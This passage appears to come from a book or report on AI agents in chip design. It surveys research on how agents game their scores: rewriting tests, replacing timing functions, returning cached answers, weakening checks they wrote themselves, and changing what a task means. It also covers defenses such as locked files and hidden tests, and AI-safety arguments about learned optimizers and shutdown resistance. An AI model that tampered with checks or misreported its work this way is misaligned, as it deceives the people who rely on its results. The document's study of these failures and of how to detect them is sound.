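In Karnofsky's terms, Design Conductor is an agent within the computer, since it carries out the actions it selects, but it is still a tool with respect to manufacturing, because it produces a layout file and people decide whether to make the chip.

Simulators, timing analysis, signoff and engineers can all still reject the agents' work. But equivalence checking assumes the RTL is correct, and the agents now write the RTL too, so someone has to compare it with a description in English. VerCore had Spike as an outside reference, and the TurboQuant design had a software version that it matched only approximately. Beyond such references, the agents wrote most of the tests, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both a design and its test. Where an agent can also edit the test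 after a failure, the check is independent only to the extent that file permissions restrict those edits.

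## How chip-design agents cheat when the score allows it

An agent that can edit any file on a computer may be able to edit the files used to score its work. For example, Design Conductor can rewrite its own tests, and a tuner may be able to loosen its clock target. Either change can make a failing design pass without improving it.

### Three ways to beat a score

The warning light from earlier should come on after ten pulses and stay on until someone presses reset. Suppose an agent designing the circuit gets a higher score for making it smaller, provided it passes a test.

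| Shortcut | In the warning-light circuit | Could a classical placer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a poor proxy | The score ignores power, so the agent picks the smallest circuit even if it uses much more power. | Yes. It can shorten the estimated wires until the router fails. |
| Fitting the visible tests | The test sends exactly ten pulses, so the agent removes the logic that stops the count at ten. In use, the light would go out at the twelfth pulse. | Not during a run, because it has no tests to fit. Its developers can tune it to the circuits used in contests. |
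| Changing the test or constraint | The agent edits the test to expect the light after seven pulses, which takes three flip-flops instead of four. | No. It can only move cells. |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers agents that write ordinary software, also lists changing tests and overfitting to them as separate shortcuts. They need different remedies, because locking the test file prevents the agent from changing the test but not from fitting the design to it.

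### A simulator that lost data

Researchers have measured very little of this cheating in hardware design. The clearest case comes from *ArchAgent* (2026), in which language models wrote rules for what to remove from a processor's cache (the small, fast memory that holds recently used data) when it fills up. A simulator called ChampSim estimated how fast the processor would run with each rule, and the search built on the best ones.

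An early rule, Policy12, appeared to beat a leading existing rule by 3%, or by 4% when the processor also fetched data in advance. But Policy12 let some writes skip the cache, and ChampSim did not support this. ChampSim had a check for such writes, but the compiler removed it from the fast version that the researchers needed for their many trials. The skipped writes were therefore lost, and the processor looked faster because it no longer had to make room for that data or send it to main memory.

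A real processor that lost data would compute wrong results, but ChampSim only replays recorded memory accesses, so no wrong result could appear. The false gain was also bigger than the real ones. On the same programs, a legitimate rule improved on earlier work by 0.9%, or 2.4% after further tuning to specific workloads.

Policy12 exploited a poor proxy, much as the evolved radio circuits did. The agent could rewrite the rule but had not changed the simulator.

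### GPU code that fooled its timing tests

The best counts of cheating come from a neighboring field, where agents write GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. As in chip design, the agent has to improve a measured number, here the running time, while keeping the function correct.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) is a set of 235 such problems. The evaluator compares a program's output with a reference and then times it over many repetitions. Automatic checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 submissions from agents, or 14.5% of the total. The last column below groups these submissions by the three kinds of shortcut.

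| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the problem called for | 259 | 6.4% | Poor proxy |
| Replaced functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | Changing the test |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% | Poor proxy |
| Saved correct answers and returned them during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Fitting the test |
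| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mixed |

About one submission in 30 involved tampering with the timer. The most common shortcut, using lower precision, is also the most debatable, because it is a normal way to speed up a program and the evaluator allows it for some problems if the results stay accurate enough. These figures include only what the checks caught, and some submissions contained precompiled code, which a reviewer of the source cannot read.

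Large gains can give a shortcut away. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early programs seemed to run over 1,000 times faster, and the researchers found that a program could score this well by returning saved answers. *SOL-ExecBench* makes such suspicion systematic by calculating the shortest time the hardware could need:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

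For one example, the calculated minimum runtime is 0.06 milliseconds. If a program appears to run faster than its minimum, either the measurement or the calculation is wrong, and the benchmark's developers investigate. Placement has no equivalent check because nobody knows the shortest possible wiring for a real chip.

### When agents write their own checks

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, studied the early planning of software systems, not chips. Their agents proposed a design and also wrote the script that checked it against limits on memory, delay and cost. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wang and Liu sort the resulting specification gaming into three kinds:

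- **Physical:** The agent invents facts about the hardware. GPT-4o's design had a delay of 550 milliseconds against a limit of 500, so the agent added an imaginary hardware speedup to the script.
- **Validation:** The agent weakens the check, for example by shrinking a stress test. Qwen-Max disabled a check on processor use.
- **Semantic:** The agent changes what the task means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly concluded that 71 gigabytes of data would not fit into 16. The same model, acting as reviewer, then suggested cutting each record to 23 bytes and keeping only three minutes of data, and the design passed.

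Wang and Liu then moved the calculations into a separate program that the agents could not edit. In 45 runs with this program, they found seven cases of semantic gaming and no physical or validation gaming. One task required a database to confirm 100,000 orders per second immediately. The agent had a fast cache confirm the orders and let the database catch up later. When Wang and Liu reworded the task to rule this out, the agent still did it in three of five runs, as often as before.

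In another test on four public design problems, GPT-4o gamed 3 of 12 runs when it wrote its own checks. Three models gamed none of 36 runs with the separate program.

The study found no physical or validation gaming, partly because the agents no longer controlled the numbers or the checks. The semantic cases are more informative for chip design. Design Conductor 2.0 wrote its own specification, and if such a specification requires less than the engineers wanted, the design will still pass a perfect check against it. The models in this study are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

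### The risk of "over-solving"

Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* about agents that fit hardware to visible tests, which they call "over-solving." Their system, HORIZON, edits a design, runs the benchmark's test, reads the errors and tries again. Across 12 groups of RTL tasks, its pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first round to 100%, counting one task with a faulty test as solved. The hardest group took 82 rounds.

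The same test guided the repairs and decided the final result, so a pass may mean only that the circuit handles the tested inputs. Yu and colleagues present this as a risk but did not measure how often it happened.

The risk depends on how many faults the tests miss. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) measured this by mutation testing, which inserts small faults into a correct design and counts how many the test catches. Bhadra could examine 46 designs from RTLLM, one of the benchmarks that HORIZON completed. For 33 of them, the test caught fewer than 95% of the faults. The median was 74%, and three tests caught none. HORIZON could therefore have achieved its perfect score on RTLLM with many faulty circuits, though these results do not show that it produced any.

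Checks can also become too loose without an agent cheating. Bhadra first reported that all 60 tests in GateTruth's main set met the 95% standard, but the software had left out 72 faults that Bhadra had judged harmless. When Bhadra ran them, the tests caught 36, which proved that those 36 were not harmless. Leaving out the other 36, which the tests missed, had inflated the results. After this and a second correction, 46 of the 60 tests met the standard.

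Agents that write tests can make similar mistakes. In a pilot for *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three agents each repaired a faulty circuit successfully. Each then wrote a test for a related circuit, meant to catch 17 hidden faults. One agent's test caught all 17, another's caught one, and the third's rejected even the correct circuit. Each agent had only one attempt, so this is weak evidence about the models. But an agent whose test misses most of the faults could approve its own broken design by mistake.

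### Locked files and hidden tests

GateTruth and CLOSER-Bench both include defenses against cheating. These are precautions, and their existence is not evidence that chip-design agents often tamper with tests.

In GateTruth's eight repair tasks, the agent may overwrite only the design file. Any change to the test, the timing constraints or the task description disqualifies the agent, and the final score uses hidden inputs. For three tasks, an equivalence check also compares the new circuit with the original. The area-reduction task has no such check, although deleting logic is an obvious way to save area. Bhadra acknowledges this gap and found that the limits on which files an agent could read had not worked during the published runs.

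Under CLOSER-Bench's design, the evaluator rebuilds the circuit from its source with clean copies of the scripts, then tests it under hidden conditions, such as different voltages and temperatures. It also looks for paths without a timing limit, because timing analysis never reports them as late. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary software, runs the agent's code under an account that cannot write to the score file. It also gives a score of zero if the code fails to build, so an agent gains nothing by preventing the tests from running.

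These measures are stronger than the instruction not to cheat that *Agentic Kernel Optimization* added to its agents' prompts, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

### Putting hard constraints first

If a score adds correctness and quality together, an agent can trade one for the other. With 30 points for correctness and 70 for small area, for example, an agent may score highest by deleting half the circuit. Ghose and colleagues recommend applying the criteria in a fixed order instead. A design must first meet the hard constraints, such as correct simulation and a legal layout, so a smaller area can't make up for a broken function. Designs that meet the constraints are ranked by quality, and then by how much computation they took.

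CLOSER-Bench's formula works in a similar way:

score = G × product of (target ÷ measured value)<sup>w</sup> over all missed targets

G is 1 if the design passes every required check and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of each target. GateTruth also gives zero to any design that fails a check, but it scores the rest differently:

score = 100 × min(P, 1.5) ÷ 1.5

Here P is the cube root of the product of three ratios: the reference design's area, delay and power, each divided by the new design's.

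Bhadra gives the example of a circuit with a tenth of the reference's area but twice its delay and power. P is the cube root of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.36, so the circuit scores 90.5, compared with 66.7 for the reference. If CLOSER-Bench used the reference's values as equally weighted targets, the reference would score 1 and the other circuit 0.63, because beating the area target would earn no extra credit.

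So a score can put constraints first and still be a poor measure of quality among the designs that pass. CLOSER-Bench's rule also has a drawback, since one agent in the pilot reached 181.7 MHz on a task with a 120 MHz target and got no credit for the extra speed. Ghose and colleagues suggest reporting the range of possible trade-offs instead of a single number.

The order of the constraints also offers no protection if the agent can edit them, so the evaluator has to keep its own copy.

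### A loose score or a goal

Cheating does not require a goal. The search that produced Policy12 kept whatever scored well, and the evolved radio circuits came from random changes to strings of bits. A language model wrote Policy12's code, but we can't tell from the result whether the model predicted that the simulator would lose the data.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a loose score by training two identical models to work out rules from examples, such as "trains with a red car go east." One model was rewarded if its answer labeled the given trains correctly, so it could simply list the eastbound trains by name. The other model's answer also had to work after the trains were renamed, so a list of names would fail. The first model used shortcuts more and more as training went on, while the second hardly used them, and since only the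 check differed, the loose score caused the cheating.

However, models can still take these shortcuts after training. Helff and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini without giving it any reward, and it produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a general rule, which makes the shortcut harder for a reader to spot.

Some of the agents' behavior looks goal-directed. Replacing a timing function improves the score only once the replacement works, so a search by small random changes would be unlikely to find it. The agent has to use what it knows about how the evaluator measures time. In Wang and Liu's study, agents that could no longer change the numbers sometimes changed the meaning of the task instead. This is easier to predict if we assume the agents were trying to pass the check than if we assume they were trying to build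 what the user wanted.

But the goal of passing the check came from the task or the training. We would have better evidence of an independent goal if an agent gave up some of its score to keep a loophole open for later projects, or if it resisted a corrected test. None of these cases shows either. They do show that an agent can do damage without such a goal, because it has many more ways to raise its score than a placer does.

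## Where people stayed in the loop, and why

People still decide which chip designs go to the factory, though they have handed over most of the work that leads up to that decision. An agent that weakens its own test therefore still needs their approval to get its chip made. The table compares the main cases on the five questions that Karnofsky's definition leaves open.

| System | What it searches over | Who sets the objective | What it can change while running | What it keeps between runs | What can reject its output |
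|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze router | Paths on a grid | Programmers | Its own map of the wires | Nothing | Design-rule checks, engineers |
| Placer | Cell positions | Programmers, with weights that engineers can adjust | Its own copy of the layout | Nothing | Router, timing analysis, signoff, engineers |
| Logic synthesis | Netlists | Engineers set limits, developers set trade-offs | Its own copy of the circuit | Normally nothing | Equivalence check, timing analysis, layout steps, engineers |
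| Evolved circuits | Settings of a physical device | Experimenters | The device, including its voltages | The population of candidates | Experimenters |
| AlphaChip | Macro positions | Researchers | Its networks and its layout | Network weights | Commercial tools, signoff, engineers |
| Settings tuner | Values of listed settings | Engineers | Settings files and which jobs run | Sometimes the best earlier settings | Router, timing analysis, signoff, engineers |
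| Design Conductor | Any file or command its computer permits | Engineers set the goal, the agent sets targets along the way | Files, other programs and, if allowed, messages to people | Written notes | Simulators, timing analysis, signoff, engineers |

In every row, people set the overall objective, and something other than the optimizer can reject the result. None of these systems can order a chip from a factory.

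How much these tools can change does not depend on how well they optimize. The maze router finds the shortest possible path for a single wire, yet it can change almost nothing. Design Conductor can change far more than any of the older programs it relies on for most of the numerical optimization.

The widest gap is between the tuner and Design Conductor. A tuner starts other programs but can only give them values from a list, whereas Design Conductor can rewrite the files those programs read. Although the entries in the last column are similar, a router has no influence on the design-rule check applied to its output, while Design Conductor writes many of its own tests.

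### From drawing wires to approving designs

Drafters once drew every wire. When routers took over, people drew the connections the router had failed to make. Once programs handled routing and the placement of small cells, engineers mostly wrote the timing limits, started the tools, read the reports and decided what to change. Tuning programs then began choosing the settings, which left engineers to define the score and pick among the finished runs. With the agents of 2026, a person might only state a goal and approve the result.

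These changes came at different times in different places, and manual work lasted much longer for circuit boards and macros than for ordinary cells.

Designing a million logic gates took 250 designers a year in 1990 and about one designer a year in 2011, according to *Design* (2011) from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), an industry planning effort. Many of the remaining people moved into checking designs. ITRS's *Design* (2001) reports that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip and FPGA projects, verification took about half of project time.

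The division of labor between toolmakers and their customers is also changing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Growing Impact On Chip Design And EDA Tools*, Intel's Sridhar Boinapally describes the EDA companies' old attitude as "You own execution," meaning that they supplied the tools and designers had to make them work. Boinapally wants agents that revise a design themselves from a higher-level specification. Thomas Andersen of Synopsys replies that the company's agents still learn their methods from human experts, who describe how they set up a flow or track down a fault.

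### What the cost estimates measure

ITRS also estimated that designing the hardware for a typical chip in a portable device cost $25.7 million in 2011, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the advances in design technology since 1993. For a simpler chip, the 2001 edition estimated $15 million with such advances and $342 million without them.

These figures come from a model of designer productivity. The 2011 chip has 48.9 million gates. Designing it takes about 41 designer-years at 1.2 million gates per designer per year, but would take over 12,000 at the 1990 rate of 4,000. Nobody would have paid for that much work, so the $7.7 billion is not an actual saving.

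Automatic layout and synthesis already existed in 1990, so the 300-fold productivity gain since then is not a gain over designing by hand. Much of it came from changes other than better tools. In ITRS's list of advances, reusing existing blocks multiplies productivity by about 18, and filling chips with identical cores doubles it again. Having one engineer take a block from RTL to layout adds a factor of 1.6. That leaves a factor of about 5 for better tools and more abstract ways of describing a design. The split is rough, and the data behind it may be thin. Design & Reuse reports hearing from several people that a famous ITRS slide of design costs rests on one company's figures for a single design.

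Even a factor of 5 is large, but the estimates don't show that software replaced 299 of every 300 designers, because engineers also stopped designing most of each chip from scratch.

### Eleven messages from a person

Few projects record exactly what people still do. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) is an exception. The two University of Tokyo researchers worked with agents to develop a very simple RISC-V core into one that runs up to three instructions at once and can execute them out of order. The final core was more than 20 times as fast as the original on the CoreMark benchmark.

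The human set goals at each stage, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote the RTL and did the detailed design, testing and analysis. For some of the work, one agent coordinated and reviewed while others did the tasks.

The surviving records for three of the improvements in the final processor contain 11 messages from the human to the coordinating agent. That agent issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews. The other agents tried 29 versions of the RTL, ran 115 simulations, prepared the design for an FPGA 40 times and ran it on the board four times. The counts show that most of the decisions about individual versions passed between agents. They don't measure how much the human contributed, because they leave out the rest of the project and a single message can decide a lot.

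An engineer used to make one of those decisions. A change to the processor's branch prediction looked good in a 10-iteration test, but it made the processor take 10% more cycles over the full 8,000. An agent rejected the change after two runs on the board. Another agent found that a circuit that decides when memory reads should wait had become stuck in a cautious state in iteration 238. That agent compared possible repairs, and the coordinating agent reviewed the comparison and chose one.

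### Who accepts the work between stages

Agents now also pass designs from one stage to the next. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 language-model systems and groups them by what each receives and hands on. In 63, the main input is something a person wrote, such as a specification in English. Another 36 work within a single stage, for example by repairing faulty RTL, and 16 carry a design from one stage to another.

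A layout program needs a netlist, the timing limits, the cell library and data about the factory's process, all in the right versions. Even with a correct netlist, an outdated file of timing limits can produce a chip that is too slow. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a handoff as complete only when the receiver has accepted everything in it, even if the agent has already reported success.

The receiver is typically another EDA program. In older flows, too, scripts made many of the acceptance decisions, along with engineers who reviewed each stage's results. So people are most prominent at the two ends of the flow, where someone has to decide what the chip is for and whether to build it. Agents are producing more of the evidence that the receivers use. Between 2024 and August 2026, the yearly number of new systems whose main output is tests or other checking material rose from 5 to 11.

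### The price of a bad chip

People may have stayed in the loop at the end of the process because manufacturing mistakes are expensive and irreversible. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, which works like a stencil, and a new design needs a new set of masks. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes of 90 to 45 nanometers, over $10 million at 7 nanometers, and as much as $40 million at 3 nanometers.

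Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) write in *LLMs in Digital EDA* that a respin, or correcting a chip and manufacturing it again, costs millions of dollars and takes several months. Suppose a final review takes $200,000 of engineers' time and a new mask set costs $10 million. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of needing a second set by two percentage points, even before counting the delay.

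The cost of the masks may matter less than the lost time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, lithographer Harry Levinson repeats a colleague's remark that a $10–20 million mask set is "just a tax" on a complex chip that cost hundreds of millions to design. Two mask specialists on the same panel still consider masks a serious expense, though one says customers often care more about speed than price.

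Reviews do not seem to be good at preventing respins, since most chips do not work the first time. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, already the lowest in over twenty years of tracking, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Recruitment for the survey changed in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less certain. Many of the 2026 respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify, and Siemens warns against naming a single cause.

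People presumably approved nearly all of those first versions. Some teams may have expected to revise the chip, and the results might have been even worse without the reviews. But human approval clearly lets some flaws through.

Cost explains why people approve designs just before manufacture, and why they were willing to leave placement and routing to programs that can simply be rerun. In the Tokyo project, a person still set the goals and approved the work, and cost doesn't explain why. An FPGA needs no masks, and Itoh and Kadomoto could prepare and test a new version in about 25 minutes.

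### What the specification leaves out

The person who wrote the specification knew what the processor was for, while the agents had only the information they were given. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026) note in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* that experienced engineers usually write the specifications. An ambiguity in a specification spreads through the later design stages and appears as a low-level fault that is hard to trace back. Design Conductor's processors with poor CPI are a mild example, because the engineers could see what the specification lacked and add a line.

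Sometimes nobody knows which requirements are missing from a specification. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct and every planned check passes, but the product fails because of how its hardware, software and power management interact. Different teams may own those parts, and the requirement that connects them may go unstated until engineers first switch on the finished chip. Harry Foster, who writes up the Siemens surveys, reported in 2022 that verification engineers often complained of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications.

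Historically, people handed a task to the tools once they could write down what counted as doing it well, and kept the tasks where they couldn't. The tasks they handed over included minimizing wire length and checking that two netlists are equivalent. This pattern explains the human role better than cost does, since it applies to an FPGA design, which needs no custom masks, as much as to a chip with a $40 million mask set.

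But an incomplete specification is a better reason to involve people at the start than to have them approve the result. A reviewer can notice that a design isn't what the team wanted, but probably won't have thought of an interaction that the team missed. Xu and colleagues expect language models to help check specifications for gaps and contradictions, so agents may also take over part of this work. When a specification has two reasonable readings, someone would still have to say which one the customer wants.

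### Someone to answer for the chip

People may also stay in the loop because a company wants someone who can explain a failure and take responsibility for it, though the evidence for this is less direct. Youngman and colleagues write that signoff requires a verifiable link between each design choice and its physical result, and that a main barrier to adopting agents is the difficulty of tracing their decisions.

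The survey figures in Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) are compatible with this. Of the 604 participants, 82.8% used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The main obstacles included trust and explainability. They also included poor data and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing tools, which have nothing to do with responsibility.

Accountability is also hard to separate from cost, because companies look for someone to answer for a mistake mainly when the mistake is expensive. And accountability is compatible with automating almost everything before the final decision. The engineering team answers for the chip as a whole, but relies on equivalence checking rather than vouching for each gate that a synthesis program chooses.

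### Approval and reach

Classical EDA programs remained tools even when nobody approved their output. OpenROAD can take a design from RTL to layout with no human involvement, and nobody inspects the placement before the router receives it. The placer in that flow still produces only positions. Removing the person made the flow faster, but no program in it gained a new kind of action.

Having a person review the result does not limit what a program can do before the review. Bird and Layzell examined their evolved circuits with an oscilloscope and could reject any of them, but by then the search had already used radio waves from nearby computers. Similarly, an engineer who reviews Design Conductor's finished layout can refuse to manufacture it, but it is too late to affect which files the agent changed, what software it ran or whom it messaged during the preceding 12 or 80 hours.

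Limits on what a router or placer could change kept it under control, and human approval mattered mainly for quality. Developers can limit language models in the same way, as they did with the clock-gating agents, which could edit the RTL but not the equivalence check.

Human approval matters more where no technical limit stops a tool from acting. If a company gave Design Conductor an account with a chip factory and permission to spend money, a required human signature might be the only thing stopping it from ordering a chip. A placer couldn't order one even without that requirement, because it outputs only the positions of components.

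### When approval becomes a formality

A signature protects the company only if the person signing might refuse. Sun's engineers spent two or three weeks checking a single synthesized circuit because they didn't trust it. Few teams could check each of the 29 versions in the Tokyo project that carefully. Human review is already the main bottleneck for Design Conductor, and the obvious way to relieve it is to review less.

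Human approval can sometimes be a formality without doing harm. Engineers stopped reading synthesized netlists long ago, but they can safely approve a netlist's logic because equivalence checking covers more cases than a reader could.

The danger is greater when the reviewer sees only that the tests passed. Youngman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of language-model designs that passed their tests failed formal equivalence checking. If the agent also wrote the tests and the summary, the reviewer has no independent evidence.

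Youngman and colleagues also ranked 46 published systems by how independently they run and how easily a person can trace their decisions. Independence rose by 8.8% of the scale a year, and traceability by 5.8%. The rankings rely on judgment and the difference is modest, but if it continues, reviewers will have more decisions to approve and relatively less information to judge them by.

It is hard to tell how often people already approve work without really checking it. Itoh and Kadomoto counted the human's messages but not how long the human spent reading the agents' work. A company could measure its own reviewers the way Bhadra measured tests, by planting faults in some of the designs they review and counting how many of those designs they send back.

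## Do strong narrow optimizers acquire goals?

Chip placement programs have become better at search without gaining new kinds of action. That record doesn't rule out that a stronger or differently trained program would start pursuing its own goals, and several writers on AI safety argue that optimizers tend to do so. Some of their arguments apply to placement programs much better than others.

### An optimizer inside the network

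Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by what happens inside it. It searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, since the person who designed it did the searching. Most trained neural networks resemble the cap in this respect. The argument that some will not has three steps:

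1. Training searches over networks and keeps those that perform well.
2. On some tasks, a network that runs its own search performs better than one that applies fixed rules of thumb, so training may produce such a network.
3. Training checks only how the network performs, so the objective of its internal search may differ from the one the developers set.

To illustrate the third step, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to search for red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would head skillfully for the furniture. A floorplanning network could go wrong in a similar way. If the best layouts of all its training blocks had macros along the edges, it might learn to search for layouts with macros there, and would do badly on a block that needs a memory in the middle.

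The second step depends on how varied the task is. Suppose there are N situations that each need a different strategy. Training effort spent on rules of thumb has to be divided among all N, whereas an improvement to the network's internal search helps in every one. Suppose also that adding one unit of internal search takes 50 units of training effort. With 20 situations, each loses 2.5 units of tuning to gain one unit of search, which isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.05 units for the same gain.

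Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be less likely when a system trains on few situations, has a narrow task, and doesn't have to predict people's behavior. By these criteria AlphaChip is an unlikely candidate. Its developers pretrained it on 20 blocks and then fine-tune it on the one block they care about, and its task is narrow and involves no people. But it is unclear what counts as a situation. Every half-finished layout is arguably a new one, and search tends to help with problems like placing the first macro, where a good position depends on hundreds of later choices.

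In many newer placers, including several that *EGGPlacer* (2026) lists, ordinary code does the search with guidance from a network, and people define how placements are scored. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in such a search may reduce the pressure on a network to learn to search by itself.

### Looking for a plan

Since the definition concerns internal structure, a good layout can't show whether the network searched for it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) developed a test for such search on a Sokoban-playing network that nobody had programmed to plan. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

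1. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity which way a box would later leave each square. These did far better than probes that received only the board.
2. They tracked the predictions while the network computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked.
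3. They altered the internal activity to represent a different plan, and this steered the network into carrying it out.

A researcher could do the same with a floorplanner. While the network places the first macro, the researcher would use a probe to try to predict where the fiftieth will go, then check whether the prediction changes as the network computes and whether altering it moves the next macro.

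No published study seems to have done this. The nearest work concerns networks for the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of points. These networks also build a solution one step at a time. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes on three of them, AM, POMO and LEHD, could distinguish good next stops from ones that were merely close. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, so all three networks contained information that looks like foresight. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025) found internal features that respond to points on the outer boundary or in dense clusters, but did not test whether these features affect the tour.

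Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, examined the same three networks as Zhang and colleagues and found that two of them mostly sweep in one direction, POMO clockwise and AM anticlockwise, while weaving between the outer and inner points. The internal activity of the third, LEHD, contains information about several of its future stops. When Askari and colleagues strengthened the signals for stops two to five steps along an alternative tour, LEHD's output shifted toward the first step of that tour.

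The foresight that Zhang's probes seemed to detect was therefore mostly habit in AM and POMO, and closer to a plan in LEHD. AM and POMO were trained by reinforcement learning, as AlphaChip was, while LEHD was trained on example solutions. Three networks are too few to show whether AlphaChip relies mostly on habit or on something closer to a plan.

A clear plan inside AlphaChip would not by itself show that the network has goals beyond chip layout. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded consist of steps and box pushes. A search inside a floorplanning network would most likely run over macro positions, because training never rewarded the network for representing anything else. Its objective could be the wrong kind of layout, as in the example with the edges, but the network would need some representation of the engineers or the computer before its objective could concern them.

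### The plan to turn the planner loose

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents* begins with someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal. The plan has to be realistic and use only that person's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and may well be the most effective. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could just arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

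A placer could output the message in Armstrong's plan, since 133 macros on a 30 × 30 grid are enough to spell out a short request in block letters. But nothing in its objective favors such a layout. To find the plan, the placer would have to represent itself as a program that someone could connect to other systems, predict how engineers would react to the message, and predict what it would accomplish afterwards. Its score would also have to depend on those later results. Wirelength is the same whether or not anyone reads the message, and arranging the macros into letters would increase it.

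One commenter on the essay suggests that a tool starts to become an agent when it can model its own internals and possible changes to them. Another objects that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop will stop, and that Google Maps, when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells, does not give a route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answers that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. This is a good answer for a planner with a broad enough model of the world, but Google Maps and a placer don't have one.

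The argument fits language models better, because their training data includes text about AI agents and chip companies. If asked how a small team could finish a processor by Friday, a model might recommend giving an AI agent access to the design tools overnight. That could be good advice, and the model could give it without having a goal of being that agent.

The word "want" in the essay's title overstates the argument. A tool that ranks a plan first has not begun to carry it out, and the person who reads the plan can refuse. Armstrong adds that the tool might conceal what the plan does, depending on how people programmed its preferences. How the tool scores plans seems especially important. If it scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, disguising the plan doesn't improve its score. If it scores each plan by what would happen after people see it, a plan they would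 reject scores badly, and a disguised version may score better.

### Long tasks and behavioral wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), connects goals to the length of a task. Long real-world projects run into obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. A system that reliably completes them must get around each obstacle and return to pursuing the same target. Soares calls this wanting in a behavioral sense and makes no claim about the system's inner states. We might say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, though we would not say this of an ordinary blender.

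Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having descendants. He adds that a system good at getting around obstacles will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

In the chip design cases, the number of unforeseen obstacles matters more than the number of hours a task takes. A week-long placement run would last more than twice as long as Design Conductor's 80-hour TurboQuant project. But the placer receives all its information at the start, and its programmer anticipated every kind of difficulty it can handle, such as overlapping cells and crowded regions. If the disk fills up, the run fails. Design Conductor had to deal with problems that nobody had listed, including a faulty unit in its own design. Soares's claim fits the chip cases well on this point,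 since the system that kept finding ways around new problems is also the one whose behavior is easiest to predict by assuming a goal.

The chip cases give less support to the two further claims. When the engineers changed the timing target mid-project, Design Conductor adapted, whereas a system attached to its original target would have treated the change as an obstacle. But nobody designed the project to test this, and an agent that follows its latest instructions would behave the same way as one that had some other goal and saw no conflict with the change.

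Critics of Soares's view expect much of a system's persistence to come from the software around its language model, which prompts the model to plan, check its work and try again. Design Conductor is built this way, as a series of sessions that share notes and a specification. If someone replaced the specification, the next session would probably work toward the new one. The target is therefore in a file that engineers can edit, but the system as a whole still persists, so this does not refute Soares.

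A system may also be able to do a task without pursuing it steadily. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities when a larger task requires several of them. Most of the models it tested, which are now old, did not use them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent stayed on course when its environment changed but became no harder, though irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behavior. If Soares is right, agents that complete longer projects should be harder to distract. Someone could test this by leaving irrelevant targets in a chip project's design files.

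### Power when every state is a layout

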